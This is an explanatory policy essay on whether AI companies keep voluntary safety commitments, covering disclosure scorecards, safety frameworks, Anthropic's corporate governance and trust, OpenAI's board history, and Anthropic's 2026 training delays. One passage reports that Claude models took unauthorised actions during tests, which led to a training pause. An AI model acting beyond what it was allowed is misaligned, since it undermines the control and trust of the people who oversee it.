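The best evidence on whether companies keep their commitments comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

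A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score badly, so the study measures disclosure better than it measures security. Governments do not clearly do better on such tests. The review of 45 federal AI requirements mentioned earlier could confirm fewer than 40 per cent from public records, although the two sets of tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The scores also predate the 2026 policy changes.

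At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, counted twelve developers with published policies, some of which came out after the deadline. That is at most 60 per cent of the 20 signatories. The promise to hold back dangerous models is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests.

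People who spoke to Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still saw the promises as a good first step, partly because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. For example, companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California and New York passed laws requiring them.

### What can hold a company to its word

Contracts bind a company if the other side is willing to enforce them. A customer can sue over a broken security promise, but the public is not a party to the contract. Insurers could make cover conditional on testing, which would bind a developer until the policy came up for renewal, usually after a year. So far this is mostly a possibility, as some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks altogether.

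A corporate charter is harder to change than a safety policy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' profits against the public purpose stated in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's charter has still changed. Willison (2026) found that its original purpose referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

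Anthropic added further protections when it listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's power has no expiry date.

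Impatient investors therefore cannot vote out the leadership for slowing down. But the arrangement protects the founders' judgement rather than any particular safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about relying on a company's formal powers. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A year later the company proposed to end the non-profit's control of its business. Government officials helped to preserve that founding commitment. The company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

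Under securities law, buyers of newly listed shares can sue if the registration document contained a serious falsehood, so a company that described safeguards it did not have would run a legal risk. The law compensates investors for their losses, but it does not stop a company from openly changing its policy. It may even encourage companies to promise less. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

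Reputation influences companies faster than litigation does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says rivals then became much more interested in those practices, though he has an obvious stake in this account. Reputation also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known promise, despite widespread criticism.

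### Anthropic slows down

Companies can also tighten their safety practices without being forced to. In summer 2026, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

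On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical staff would move from frontier development to projects such as alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

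No law required any of this, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage in a close race. But Anthropic announced it after it had begun, and could end it without anyone's consent. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether outsiders could distinguish it from an ordinary gap between training runs. After the summer pause, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei himself argues for a federal law that sets a minimum states can exceed.

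### Who can change the rules

| | Who can change it | How fast | Notice | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | No minimum period | New text by the day it takes effect | Trustees and staff; outsiders have no formal role |
| Executive order | The president | Same day | None required | Courts, if the change is unlawful |
| Federal regulation | The agency | Often a year or more | Published proposal, generally with at least 30 days for comments | Anyone can comment; people it injures can sue |
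| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Weeks at the fastest, usually far longer | Public bill | Members of Congress, the president and voters |

Anthropic's policy is about as easy to change as an executive order. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were technical, and being able to make them quickly helps prevent the policy drift that affects fixed thresholds in statutes. But the same procedure can also remove a basic duty, as it did with the duty to pause, and that is a problem.

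SB 53 makes a developer follow its published framework but lets the developer rewrite that framework. A large developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the new version just because it is weaker. Voters can replace the legislators who allowed this, but neither they nor the users of Anthropic's models can vote on who sits on its board.

### What outsiders can keep going

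Universities, standards bodies and non-profit evaluators can preserve methods and records when governments and companies change course. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford produced the scorecard on the White House promises and could repeat it under any president. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI, and it reviews its standards at least every five years. Also in 2023, METR proposed the idea behind company safety policies, before any developer had one.

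None of these bodies can make a developer cooperate. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and evaluators need access that a company can withdraw. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and lets them publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But it requires a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covering models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research leaves out important information. Even then, a reviewer who thinks a model is too dangerous can say so publicly but cannot stop its release.
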